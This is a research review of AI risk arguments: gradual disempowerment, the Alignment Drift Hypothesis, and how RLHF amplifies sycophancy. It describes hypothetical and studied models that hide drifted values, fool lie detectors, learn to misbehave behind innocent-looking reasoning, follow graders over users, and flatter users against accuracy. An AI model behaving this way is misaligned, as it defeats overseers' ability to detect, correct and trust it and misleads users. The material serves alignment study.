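The most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues' paper is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes that AI researcher Tom Davidson wrote after a couple of days with it. Davidson asks how the leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies could lose control if their AI systems were aligned. Each leader could ask a truthful, superhuman adviser where things were heading. Leaders who learned that they would soon be powerless would have good reason to change course. There are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them cooperate.

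Such an adviser would also make the gradual loss of control that Christiano describes much less likely. A mayor who asked it why burglary reports had fallen would learn that the new form was discouraging victims from reporting.

Kulveit replies that this overestimates how much power leaders have as individuals. A president or chief executive is often more a servant of an institution than its master, and a ministry's AI systems will be aligned to the ministry. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, which collects revenue in the name of a king who has little say in how the government spends it. The example shows that someone can keep formal power without real power, but not that the change happens quietly, since English kings lost much of their power through a civil war and a revolution.

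According to the paper, knowing about a problem may not be enough. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards. Even leaders who want to cooperate have to agree on how to divide the benefits.

Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about money and culture. Davidson expects people to keep owning companies and land, so income would shift from wages to owners but still go to humans. AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax anything AI systems earned for themselves. Kulveit answers that property and taxes both depend on the state to enforce them. This is a good reply, because people who can still earn a wage can recover from losing their savings, but people who live entirely off investments cannot.

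Davidson argues that human customers would still decide which cultural products sell, and that they would see people hooked on harmful content doing badly and copy those who were thriving. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what customers want. If so, their choices are a weaker safeguard than Davidson assumes, though people can still easily see when a friend is doing very badly.

Truthful advisers protect powerful people much better than everyone else. An ordinary resident could be told accurately what the police were doing and still be unable to change it. Davidson accepts this and expects the process, if it happens at all, to leave a small group of people in control. His rough personal guess is that the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

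In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only feedback that makes things worse, in societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. But people act on what they expect. A bank can fail merely because its customers believe it will, and fear of losing control to AI could likewise lead people outside the elite to form mass movements before the loss occurs.

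The criticism is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries and includes public resistance to surveillance, although in her account the resistance only leads to more surveillance. But the criticism does expose a gap in both arguments. Jedlička thinks conflict could slow or reverse the spread of AI but could also be among the most damaging consequences, so he doesn't conclude that people are safe.

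Davidson also thinks that a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond, so most of the work can wait. But *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" may mean only a few years. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to lose leverage in the meantime, which would make waiting riskier.

### Does competition force the outcome?

Competition is the most likely reason people wouldn't stop even when advisers can warn them. For example, one security company might let its AI system act immediately, while another has a manager approve each of its system's decisions. If customers prefer the faster service, the second company has to stop requiring approval or lose its contracts, even if both owners would rather keep people in charge.

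Davidson thinks the pressure is much weaker than it looks. Governments can regulate companies, and only a few states and companies lead in AI. Competition rewards owners for letting AI do the work, but gives them no obvious reason to let it keep the profits. The owner of the cautious company could remove the manager, let the AI run the business and still decide how to spend what it earns. Davidson adds that handing decisions to an aligned AI could give people more effective control, since people are often selfish and incompetent. This fits Chin and colleagues' definition of control, which doesn't require people to make every decision.

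A lot depends on whether a company that keeps control of its AI loses market share once or continually. If it loses 10% of its share once, it keeps 90%. If it loses 2% of its remaining share every year, about half is left after 34 years. Safety research that made AI permanently trustworthy would cause a one-time loss, while checking every new system by hand would cause a continuing one, because competitors who skipped the checks would keep gaining share. Neither side has measured which case is closer to the truth.

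Davidson also constructs the strongest opposing argument he can, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt AI models for particular customers. The products that sell best are slightly misaligned. They subtly flatter and manipulate people but don't seek power. Their users adopt beliefs that justify relying on them, such as the belief that nobody needs to care what happens in 20 years, and treat warnings as attacks on their status. People who insist on truthful AI start fewer companies and control a shrinking share of the economy. Competition therefore both weakens human oversight and favors misaligned AI.

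### Is this an alignment problem?

The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power. Kulveit disagrees if "aligned" means roughly that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He agrees that the problem would disappear if "aligned" meant something as ambitious as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

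Kulveit is right that alignment is not enough if it means matching what developers and users intend, as it does here. The police system could do exactly what its developer and the police chief intended while residents lost any say over it. Retraining the model would not help, because the problem is whom the system serves. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* calls this a "Phase 2" problem, one that remains after people have solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse in "Phase 1". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also places much of the remedy outside the model, in how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

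Misalignment could still make the process much worse. An adviser that slants its answers to please the mayor removes the safeguard Davidson relies on most, even if it doesn't want power.

Davidson doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because developers would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment. If those systems were aligned enough to make progress, each generation would make the next better aligned. If they were too misaligned to help, they might be sabotaging the work, which is the danger that people who fear a takeover describe. He accepts that slight misalignment could last, for example if AI systems had no wish to sabotage the research but no motive to do it well. It could also last if people liked the misaligned behavior, such as flattery, because developers might not see it as a fault to fix.

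## Does repeated modification push an aligned system out of alignment?

Developers can fix slight misalignment only if their corrections keep working through hundreds of updates. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) explore a reason to doubt that they will in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, published on 15 November 2025 on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They describe the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which is that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, such as rounds of training or changes to its memory. Under this hypothesis, drift occurs even if developers select for alignment at every step, as long as they keep using the same unreliable measures of it.

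An imaginary system called Agent-0 illustrates the hypothesis. Its long-term memory lets it learn new research topics over months, but also changes how it behaves. Sometimes Agent-0 thinks about moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values, and sometimes its attitude to something like democracy shifts for no reason it can identify. At first the changes are obvious. Agent-0 develops strange personality traits in long chats, or goes berserk, and developers fine-tune the problem away. As it becomes more strategic, its copies begin to keep their new values secret. Lie detectors still pick this up, so the developers adjust the training until the detectors stop firing.

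Each fix works for a while, but the agents drift again as their memories grow longer. Agents that developers have corrected can drift again, while misaligned agents that no detector catches stay as they are, so hidden misalignment becomes more common. Adding detectors slows this but doesn't stop it. A filter that removes only the faults it can find will leave the others behind even if no system is trying to hide anything, so Agent-0's secrecy makes the story more alarming than it needs to be.

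A hypothetical example shows how a small risk per update could accumulate. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of making an aligned system drift. Checks catch 90% of drifted systems, which the developers replace with aligned ones, and the other 10% also pass every later check. Each update then has a 0.1% chance of causing undetected drift. The chance of undetected drift is about 9.5% after 100 updates (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) and about 63% after 1,000. If the checks caught 99% of drifted systems, the chance would take 1,000 updates to reach 9.5%.

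### Is misalignment like entropy?

Clymer and colleagues borrow one argument for the hypothesis from thermodynamics. A warm pot in a cold room is an unusual arrangement, with fast molecules inside the pot and slow ones outside. Random motion spreads the heat out, because there are far more ways for it to be spread out than concentrated. An aligned AI system is also in an unusual state, so haphazard changes to its weights or memory might make it misaligned.

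In the analogy, selecting for alignment is the burner that keeps the pot warm. It might eventually stop working, as a burner does when the gas runs out. Clymer and colleagues admit this parallel is "probably just a cute coincidence", but they point to a familiar problem in training. A language model that trains for long enough against a fixed reward model learns to exploit flaws in that reward model, for example by using high-scoring words such as "wedding" and "family". Researchers therefore limit the number of training steps. If drift keeps pushing a system towards misalignment, the system might likewise come to exploit flaws in a fixed set of alignment tests.

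They then raise a strong objection to their own argument. A system with hidden misalignment is in an unusual state too, since it must have the wrong aims, pass every test and do its job as well as an aligned system would. Haphazard changes should spoil that state as well. The analogy therefore gives no reason to expect systems to move from alignment to hidden misalignment more often than they move back.

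The made-up example ignored the chance that a system with hidden drift returns to alignment. Suppose that chance is also 0.1% at each update. In the long run, about half of all systems would have hidden drift. If returning were ten times as likely, the share would settle at about 9%, and if it were a tenth as likely, at about 91%. The case for worrying about drift therefore depends on systems being much more likely to develop hidden misalignment than to recover from it.

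The "counting argument" tries to show that it is. Far more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment, so there may be far more ways for a model to be misaligned. Clymer and colleagues make this precise by treating every possible setting of a model's weights as a point in a space. The argument then needs three claims about that space:

- The regions of hidden misalignment are, taken together, much larger than the regions of alignment.
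- A path connects the two along which the model's training score never gets much worse, since otherwise training would push the model back.
- After many training steps, a model is more likely to end up in a larger region, wherever it started.

Clymer and colleagues knew of no experiments that had tested these claims when they wrote. The number of possible goals is also weak evidence for the claim about size, because a long list of goals could correspond to a small region. A model that has learned from human writing may represent a few human-like motives very easily and most other conceivable goals hardly at all.

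### A population that selects for slow drift

To see how fast drift might be, Clymer and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 agents, all aligned at the start. Each agent has its own probability of drifting at each step and an attribute that determines whether its misalignment could be detected. At every step, some aligned agents become misaligned, and the simulation replaces detectably misaligned agents with aligned ones. The new agents take their drift probability and detectability from values in the population at that point.

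Drift in this simulation was surprisingly slow. Agents that drift quickly and detectably disappear early, so after 10 steps most of the remaining agents take more than 10 steps to drift, and after 20 steps most take more than 20. Alignment therefore falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the population loses about as much between steps 10 and 20 as between steps 20 and 40, or 40 and 80. If each doubling reduced alignment by five percentage points, the population would lose only 30 points between steps 20 and 1,280. Alignment falls much faster in the 1% example because the chance of drift never changes.

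The result depends heavily on the agents' starting attributes. In the first run, many agents had a drift probability close to zero. When Clymer and colleagues started with a different spread of probabilities, the drift took longer to slow down, which gave undetectable misalignment more time to build up. A developer whose agents are all copies of one model might have few slow-drifting agents to select from, so selection might help little.

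The simulation also gives a system no way to return to alignment once it is undetectably misaligned. It assumes the imbalance that the counting argument is meant to establish, so it can only show how quickly drift would happen if the argument were right.

### How training wears out a detector

Developers who train a model against a detector may damage the detector. Clymer and colleagues show this with a second toy model, which has four numbers for training to adjust: capability, alignment, the detector's bias and the detector's variance. Training rewards capability and a high detector reading, and occasionally gives alignment a tiny push downwards. The reading is

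*reading* = min(1, (*alignment* + *bias*) × *noise*),

where the noise varies randomly around 1 and a reading of 1 means "fully aligned".

Noise alone is enough to make the detector overstate alignment. With alignment at 1 and no bias, a noise factor of 0.9 gives a reading of 0.9, which is a false alarm. A factor of 1.1 doesn't offset this, because the reading can't go above 1. If the bias rises to 0.2, the same low factor gives 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, which counts as 1. The false alarm disappears and the training score improves, so training increases the bias even if nothing pushes the model towards misalignment.

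The bias also grows without any noise. Suppose a small push lowers alignment from 1 to 0.95. Training can restore the reading by raising either alignment or bias, and it raises both equally because the formula adds them. The reading returns to 1 with alignment at 0.975 and bias at 0.025. After 20 such pushes, alignment has fallen to 0.5, but the detector still reads 1. Clymer and colleagues compare this to hammering a nail into the side of a box on a slippery floor, where each blow drives the nail in but also moves the box away.

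However, a lie detector might rely on the same internal representations that a model uses to reason about its situation, so distorting them to fool the detector could make the model worse at writing code. When Clymer and colleagues added a penalty for detector bias, alignment no longer fell to zero, and a high enough penalty kept the model aligned. One reader of the post concluded that a good detector is one that a model can evade only by becoming less capable.

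The equal split between alignment and bias comes from the formula, and in a real model either could be much easier to change than the other. The erosion also requires developers to train against the detector. They could instead use it only to check models, but keeping the models that pass would still favour those whose faults it misses.

Real models show some evidence of this erosion. Clymer and colleagues cite work by Cundy and others, who found that lie detectors became less effective after models were trained against them, though it is unclear whether longer training would make the detectors useless. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a second model detected misbehaviour from its written reasoning. The first model learned to misbehave while writing reasoning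 that looked innocent.

A study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Kaplan also describes, comes closer to the Agent-0 story. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in other ways. Safety training on chat-style prompts then made it look aligned in chat tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. However, the misalignment came from cheating that training had rewarded, not from random drift, and testing the model on another kind of task was enough to reveal it.

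### An early test and a doubtful verdict

Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment to test the simpler half of their hypothesis, that systems drift when nothing selects for alignment. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of ordinary instructions and answers that neither rewards nor penalises alignment. They then gave the model scenarios in which it had to choose between obeying the law and protecting itself. In one, an AI had to advise on a law requiring off-switches. It could advise honestly or exaggerate the technical difficulties so that legislators would drop the idea.

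Llama-3-70B hardly drifted, while GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so as its fine-tuning went on. Neither result fits the hypothesis, and Clymer and colleagues could not explain why the two models differed. The test is weak evidence for or against the hypothesis, because its scenarios set out the good and bad options openly and could have missed a model that had learned to hide its aims.

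Clymer and colleagues found a better counterexample in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that its developers did not train to be harmless or honest. The hypothesis predicts that such a model would be much more likely than others to have coherent bad goals, but its written reasoning seemed mostly benign. Most of the misalignment they had seen in other models looked like a character copied from the training text or a behaviour that reinforcement learning had rewarded, rather than the chance goals that the counting argument would predict.

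They guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be wrong or harmless, but they still consider it a real possibility. It would be harmless if developers improved their tests faster than new kinds of misalignment got past them. Future systems may be better at hiding misalignment, train for longer, carry more memories, and pass bad ideas to one another. But systems that drift quickly tend to get caught, many people keep roughly the same values for a decade, and AI systems can do a growing share of the work of checking for drift.

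Clymer and colleagues compare such a population of AI systems to an authoritarian country where people become rebels once a decade on average and the regime spends 10% of national income on finding rebels. They think such a country might well stay loyal. The comparison works only if the searchers stay loyal too. If AI systems do much of the checking and also drift, the detection rate could fall just as drift becomes more common.

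### When harmless training does damage

A full test of the hypothesis would require hundreds of updates, with developers using the same imperfect detector to correct the system after each one. Experiments in 2026 tested parts of the hypothesis. The most basic question is whether training on something unrelated damages alignment at all.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that a truly random update would almost never push an aligned model out of alignment. Earlier work suggests that alignment depends on a small number of directions in weight space. If a model has *n* weights and *d* of these sensitive directions, a random update puts only about *d*/*n* of its squared length into them. With a billion weights and a thousand sensitive directions, that is one part in a million. This counts against the comparison with the warm pot, because nearly every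 random change leaves alignment almost untouched.

Each step of real training follows the slope of the training objective rather than a random direction. Springer and colleagues prove that even if the first steps avoid the sensitive directions, the path can still curve into them, because the slope changes as the weights move. Under their conditions, movement into those directions grows at least with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that movement. The damage therefore grows at least with the fourth power of training time, a rate at which doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

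The fourth-power law doesn't contradict the simulation, in which drift slows down, because the two describe different situations. The simulation follows a population from which developers keep removing misaligned agents, while the law describes the early part of a single training run without correction. The law also assumes that the new task and alignment interact through the curvature, which need not be true of every task. Its simplest version assumes that the model starts perfectly aligned.

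Real models can lose their safety training quickly. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples badly weakened models' refusals. Even with the examples that conflicted least with safety training, more than 52% of harmful requests succeeded in every condition.

There is less evidence on repeated rounds of training. *SafeAnchor* (2026), which proposes a defence, argues that training a model on one domain after another compounds the damage, and that earlier defences dealt only with single rounds. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a two-round experiment by Ung and colleagues in which a model ended up less safe when the safety training came first than when it came last. Developers may therefore be able to undo some of the damage by finishing with safety training.

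These results support the first half of the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, that alignment wears away if nobody maintains it. They provide little evidence about the second half, because a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests fails an obvious test, and its developers can then find and correct the problem.

Kaplan's own experiment shows how drift could go unnoticed even when nothing selects for hiding it. He fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and tested whether they would seek extra resources, accept human oversight and refuse harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason before answering, changed its behaviour as the harmful share grew. Qwen3.5-9B, which does reason first, behaved like a model trained only on correct advice even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, and the change appeared in its answers only at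 90%.

When Kaplan switched off Qwen's reasoning, the model's behaviour shifted steadily with the harmful share. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so it was not hiding a bad plan. It seems to have overridden tendencies that the fine-tuning had changed. A developer who tested the model only with reasoning on could approve it, and an operator who later turned reasoning off to save money would get the drifted behaviour.

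### Which stages of training move a model's values?

The number of updates appears to matter less than what they reward. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning largely set their models' values, while preference training on two popular datasets changed them much less. The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets differed mainly in style and took nearly the same positions. Preference training still caused some sizeable shifts. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, the average probability of a supportive stance on climate change rose by 0.27.

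Bhatia and colleagues then built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When the preferred answers were the supportive ones, DPO raised a small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, did not change it, probably because of its penalty for moving away from the reference model. Loosening the penalty allowed larger shifts.

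Training can also exaggerate the opinions in its data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three models on answers to survey questions that divided two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied the share of answers that matched each group's majority view. After supervised fine-tuning, the models gave the more common answer 13 to 17 percentage points more often than it appeared in the data, so a 70% majority would become roughly 85%. The models generally did not overshoot on questions not covered in training, and the effect largely disappeared when they reasoned before answering.

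Liu and colleagues then tried to remove the preferences they had created. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data worked for every version of the models, but DPO on balanced data barely changed the preferences. DPO followed by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of a model's own answers, failed to balance four of 11 Llama versions and eight of 11 OLMo versions, whatever mix of opinions the last stage used. A correction can therefore fail if developers choose the wrong method, even when they know exactly what is wrong.

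Liu and colleagues also had the trained models answer maths problems and other tasks that contained no survey questions, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up some of the original models' preferences. A developer who trains a new model on an older model's answers could therefore pass on a drifted value, even after removing every example that mentions the topic.

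*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports little sign that later training stages changed safety-related behaviour in the company's own models. The team compared production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. They scored very similarly on tests of harmful responses, cheating and choices in alignment dilemmas. If many updates caused drift by themselves, the production models should have scored worse. The team does not claim that this holds for other model families, and one reader suggested that Google's later safety training might simply be ineffective.

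An OpenAI model changed in a consistent direction during reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader preferred a certain coding style and that users or developers preferred the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. The difference between the copies' behaviour showed how far the model followed its grader's preference over that of users or developers.

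That gap tended to grow over the run, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. In a test where finishing a task meant breaking a promise to a supervisor, the later version's honesty depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Fixed tests would miss this kind of misalignment, because a model that does whatever it believes the grader will reward will also do well on an alignment test it recognises.

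Such a result still counts as value drift, which need not be random. One reader of the 2025 post disagreed, arguing that a developer who rewards something other than alignment will naturally get something other than alignment. The reader's point matters for prevention, though, because developers can change what they reward but can do little about random drift except keep correcting it.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run. The model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 alignment-related benchmarks, including ones on deception and cheating that its training had not covered. Training on good behaviour in health conversations alone also improved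 behaviour in other areas.

When the researchers then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, a model that had received this training lost much less of its alignment outside medicine than one that had not. The second model had received no reinforcement learning at all, so ordinary reinforcement learning might explain some of the resistance. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every modification weakens alignment. The order of training may also matter. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the traits a model has when reinforcement learning begins affect which traits grow. If so, the same training could entrench good behaviour in one model and bad behaviour in another.

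## How does optimisation turn a slight bias towards agreement into sycophancy?

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Training strengthens whatever raises a model's score, and agreeing with people may raise it. Raters might only slightly prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, but training can turn that slight preference into a strong habit. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens.

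### From raters' choices to a reward gap

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. One possible answer agrees and another corrects the mistake. In RLHF, raters compare pairs of answers like these, and a reward model learns scores that account for their choices. Under the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

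*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If two answers have equal scores, raters should choose each 50% of the time. If they choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, its score must be higher than the other's by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

Shapira and colleagues calculate this log-odds figure for every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, and call the average the raters' bias on that prompt. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences perfectly, agreement earns more reward on average than correction exactly when the bias is positive. A reward model that only approximates their preferences still gives agreement more reward if the bias is large enough relative to the model's error.

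Because the bias is an average of log-odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten. In the tenth pair, the agreeing answer is absurd, and they choose the correction 95% of the time. The bias is then about −0.11, so the reward model favours correction even though raters slightly prefer agreement in most pairs.

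Real raters seem to lean slightly towards agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded the answers in three large collections of human comparisons. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in about 59% of pairs in both Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and in about 52% in Community Alignment.

Much of this preference for agreement is harmless, because it was often strongest where the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the answer they like better, they also strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims. On these claims, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, which sampled raters across five countries to study diverse values, it won 2 points less often than it lost. Developers can therefore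 change the bias by changing whom they ask and how.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that if shared mistakes cause much of this bias, it should be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers.

### From a reward gap to a sycophantic model

RLHF next trains the main model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training maximises

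*average reward* − (1/*β*) × KL(*new* ‖ *base*),

where the KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution of answers is from the base model's. The number *β* is the optimisation pressure, and a larger *β* makes it cheaper to move away. The solution has an exact form:

*new*(*y*) = *base*(*y*) × exp(*β* *r*(*y*)) / *Z*.

Training multiplies the probability of each answer *y* by the exponential of *β* times its reward, then divides by *Z* so that the probabilities add up to 1.

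Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model endorses a false belief 30% of the time, agreement earns 0.2 more reward than correction, and *β* is 5. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(5 × 0.2), or about 2.72. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1.16, so the model now endorses the false belief 54% of the time. Raters who prefer agreement just 55% of the time would produce this reward gap, so in this example a slight preference nearly doubles how often the model endorses the false belief.

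The main theorem covers any behaviour that one can score with a bounded number *g*, such as 1 for an answer that endorses the false belief and 0 for one that doesn't:

*average g after training* − *average g before* = Cov(*g*, exp(*βr*)) / *Z*.

The covariance is taken over the base model's own answers. Training increases sycophancy exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that the weight exp(*βr*), which grows with the reward, is higher on average for agreeing answers than for the others. In the illustration, the covariance is 0.36 and *Z* is 1.52, so sycophancy rises by 0.36/1.52, or about 24 percentage points.

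For weak optimisation pressure, exp(*βr*) is close to 1 + *βr*, and the theorem reduces to a comparison of averages. Sycophancy on a prompt rises if

*average r of agreeing answers* > *average r of correcting answers*.

This mean-gap condition can be misleading under strong pressure, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the few highest-scoring answers. Suppose every correction earns 0.2, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn nothing and the tenth, which is flattering, earns 1. Corrections have the higher average, 0.2 compared with 0.1. If 30% of answers agree at the start, training with *β* = 1 lowers that share slightly, to 29%, but training with *β* = 5 raises it to 71%. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would expect stronger training to reduce agreement.

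A model that already answers correctly almost every time is safer. The covariance contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the base model's rate of agreement, and this factor is tiny when *p* is close to 0. With the original reward gap and *β* = 5, optimisation raises the rate at which a model endorses the false belief from 1% to only 2.7%.

Repeated rounds of training can remove that protection. If the developers in the illustration run a second round and measure closeness to the first round's model, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.72 again. Agreement rises from 54% to 76%, and a third round takes it to 90%. Three rounds have the same effect as one round with *β* = 15. If every round restarts from the original model, with the same rewards and *β*, agreement stays at 54%. The model that began at 1% would reach 60% after five rounds that each built on the last.

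These figures assume that the reward gap never changes. Raters might tire of flattery as it became more obvious, or get used to it and want more. Experiments with repeated rounds could test whether real models follow such a path.

### Testing and blocking the amplification

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added pressure from a user, such as a wrong suggestion or "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them. The answers that endorsed the mistake received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

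The researchers then increased the optimisation pressure without any training, by sampling *N* answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others. Part of this is guaranteed because the method selects for high reward. But they had measured the averages on a different model's answers, so the test also shows that the mean gap is a usable guide beyond the answers used to calculate it. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version without that training.

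On most prompts, the reward models scored correcting the user higher than agreeing. More optimisation can therefore make a model less sycophantic overall, depending on which prompts are used and how far apart the scores are.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. When the user's belief is false, developers subtract a penalty *λ* from the reward of any answer that agrees:

*λ* = max(0, (1/*β*) × ln(*m*_agree / *m*_correct)),

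where *m*_agree and *m*_correct are the averages of exp(*βr*) for each kind of answer. In the illustration the penalty is exactly 0.2, which cancels the reward gap and leaves agreement at 30%. They prove that the resulting model stays as close as possible to the one that ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all models that agree no more often than the base model.

They have not tested this exact correction, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy when a reward model selected among answers. Developers would need to know when a user is wrong and have a reliable detector of agreement. Agreement is often implicit, for example when an answer accepts a loaded question. A model trained against a detector that catches only explicit agreement could learn to agree more subtly, much as in the earlier toy model of a worn-out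 detector. The penalty also would not address the 30% that was present before RLHF began.

### Is preference training really the source?

That starting level may be most of the problem. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) dispute the common view that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They studied three small open models whose developers had published a version after each stage of training, and ran three tests on every version. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The Perez test measures how often a model sides with a user's stated opinion, and ELEPHANT measures how far it protects a user's self-image when giving advice.

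| Test | Model | After pre-training | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
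| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and three of those four rises were in OLMo 3. Supervised fine-tuning coincided with large increases on the two tests of opinions and advice, but models gave up correct answers most readily after pre-training alone.

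Yang and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data. They first found a direction in each model's activations that separates siding with the user from disagreeing. Pushing the activations along it made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic but had little effect on OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each dataset activated that direction. Fine-tuning and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets were all fine-tuning sets. A high score does not prove that a dataset taught sycophancy. Many of the top datasets contain personas and cheerful words such as "glad", so the direction may partly track a warm tone.

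The theorem and these results are compatible. The theorem describes how far optimisation moves a model from its starting point, whereas the 92% figure compares the starting point with the result. OLMo 3's rise from 60.5% to 63.8% on SycEval is still amplification, even though most of its sycophancy came earlier. A model that already sides with users 92% of the time also has little room to become more sycophantic.

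Averages can also hide the effect. Suppose a model agrees with false beliefs 60% of the time, agreement earns 0.2 more reward on 35% of prompts and 0.2 less on the rest, and *β* is 5. Agreement rises to 80% where the reward favours it and falls to 36% elsewhere, so the overall rate drops to about 51%. A benchmark would show an improvement, even though the model had become much more sycophantic on the topics where the reward favours agreement. In all three of Yang and colleagues' models, the preferred answers in the preference data scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones, so there was probably some pressure towards agreement even where the benchmark scores fell.

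The two findings may also be linked through the data. Leading models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizable share of the fine-tuning examples. If RLHF raised one of those models from 30% to 54% agreement and developers then fine-tuned a new model on its answers, the new model could start near 54%. The table would then show all of that agreement as an effect of supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule this out. Their only check was to score a dataset of human preferences, which scored lower than both kinds of training data. This is some evidence against human raters being the original source, but it doesn't show what the leading models learned from their own training.

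Preferences can also come from written rules or AI judges. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as a reason to consider these sources, which might avoid human raters' bias. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that an AI judge can introduce a bias of its own. They selected 20 admirable-sounding values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

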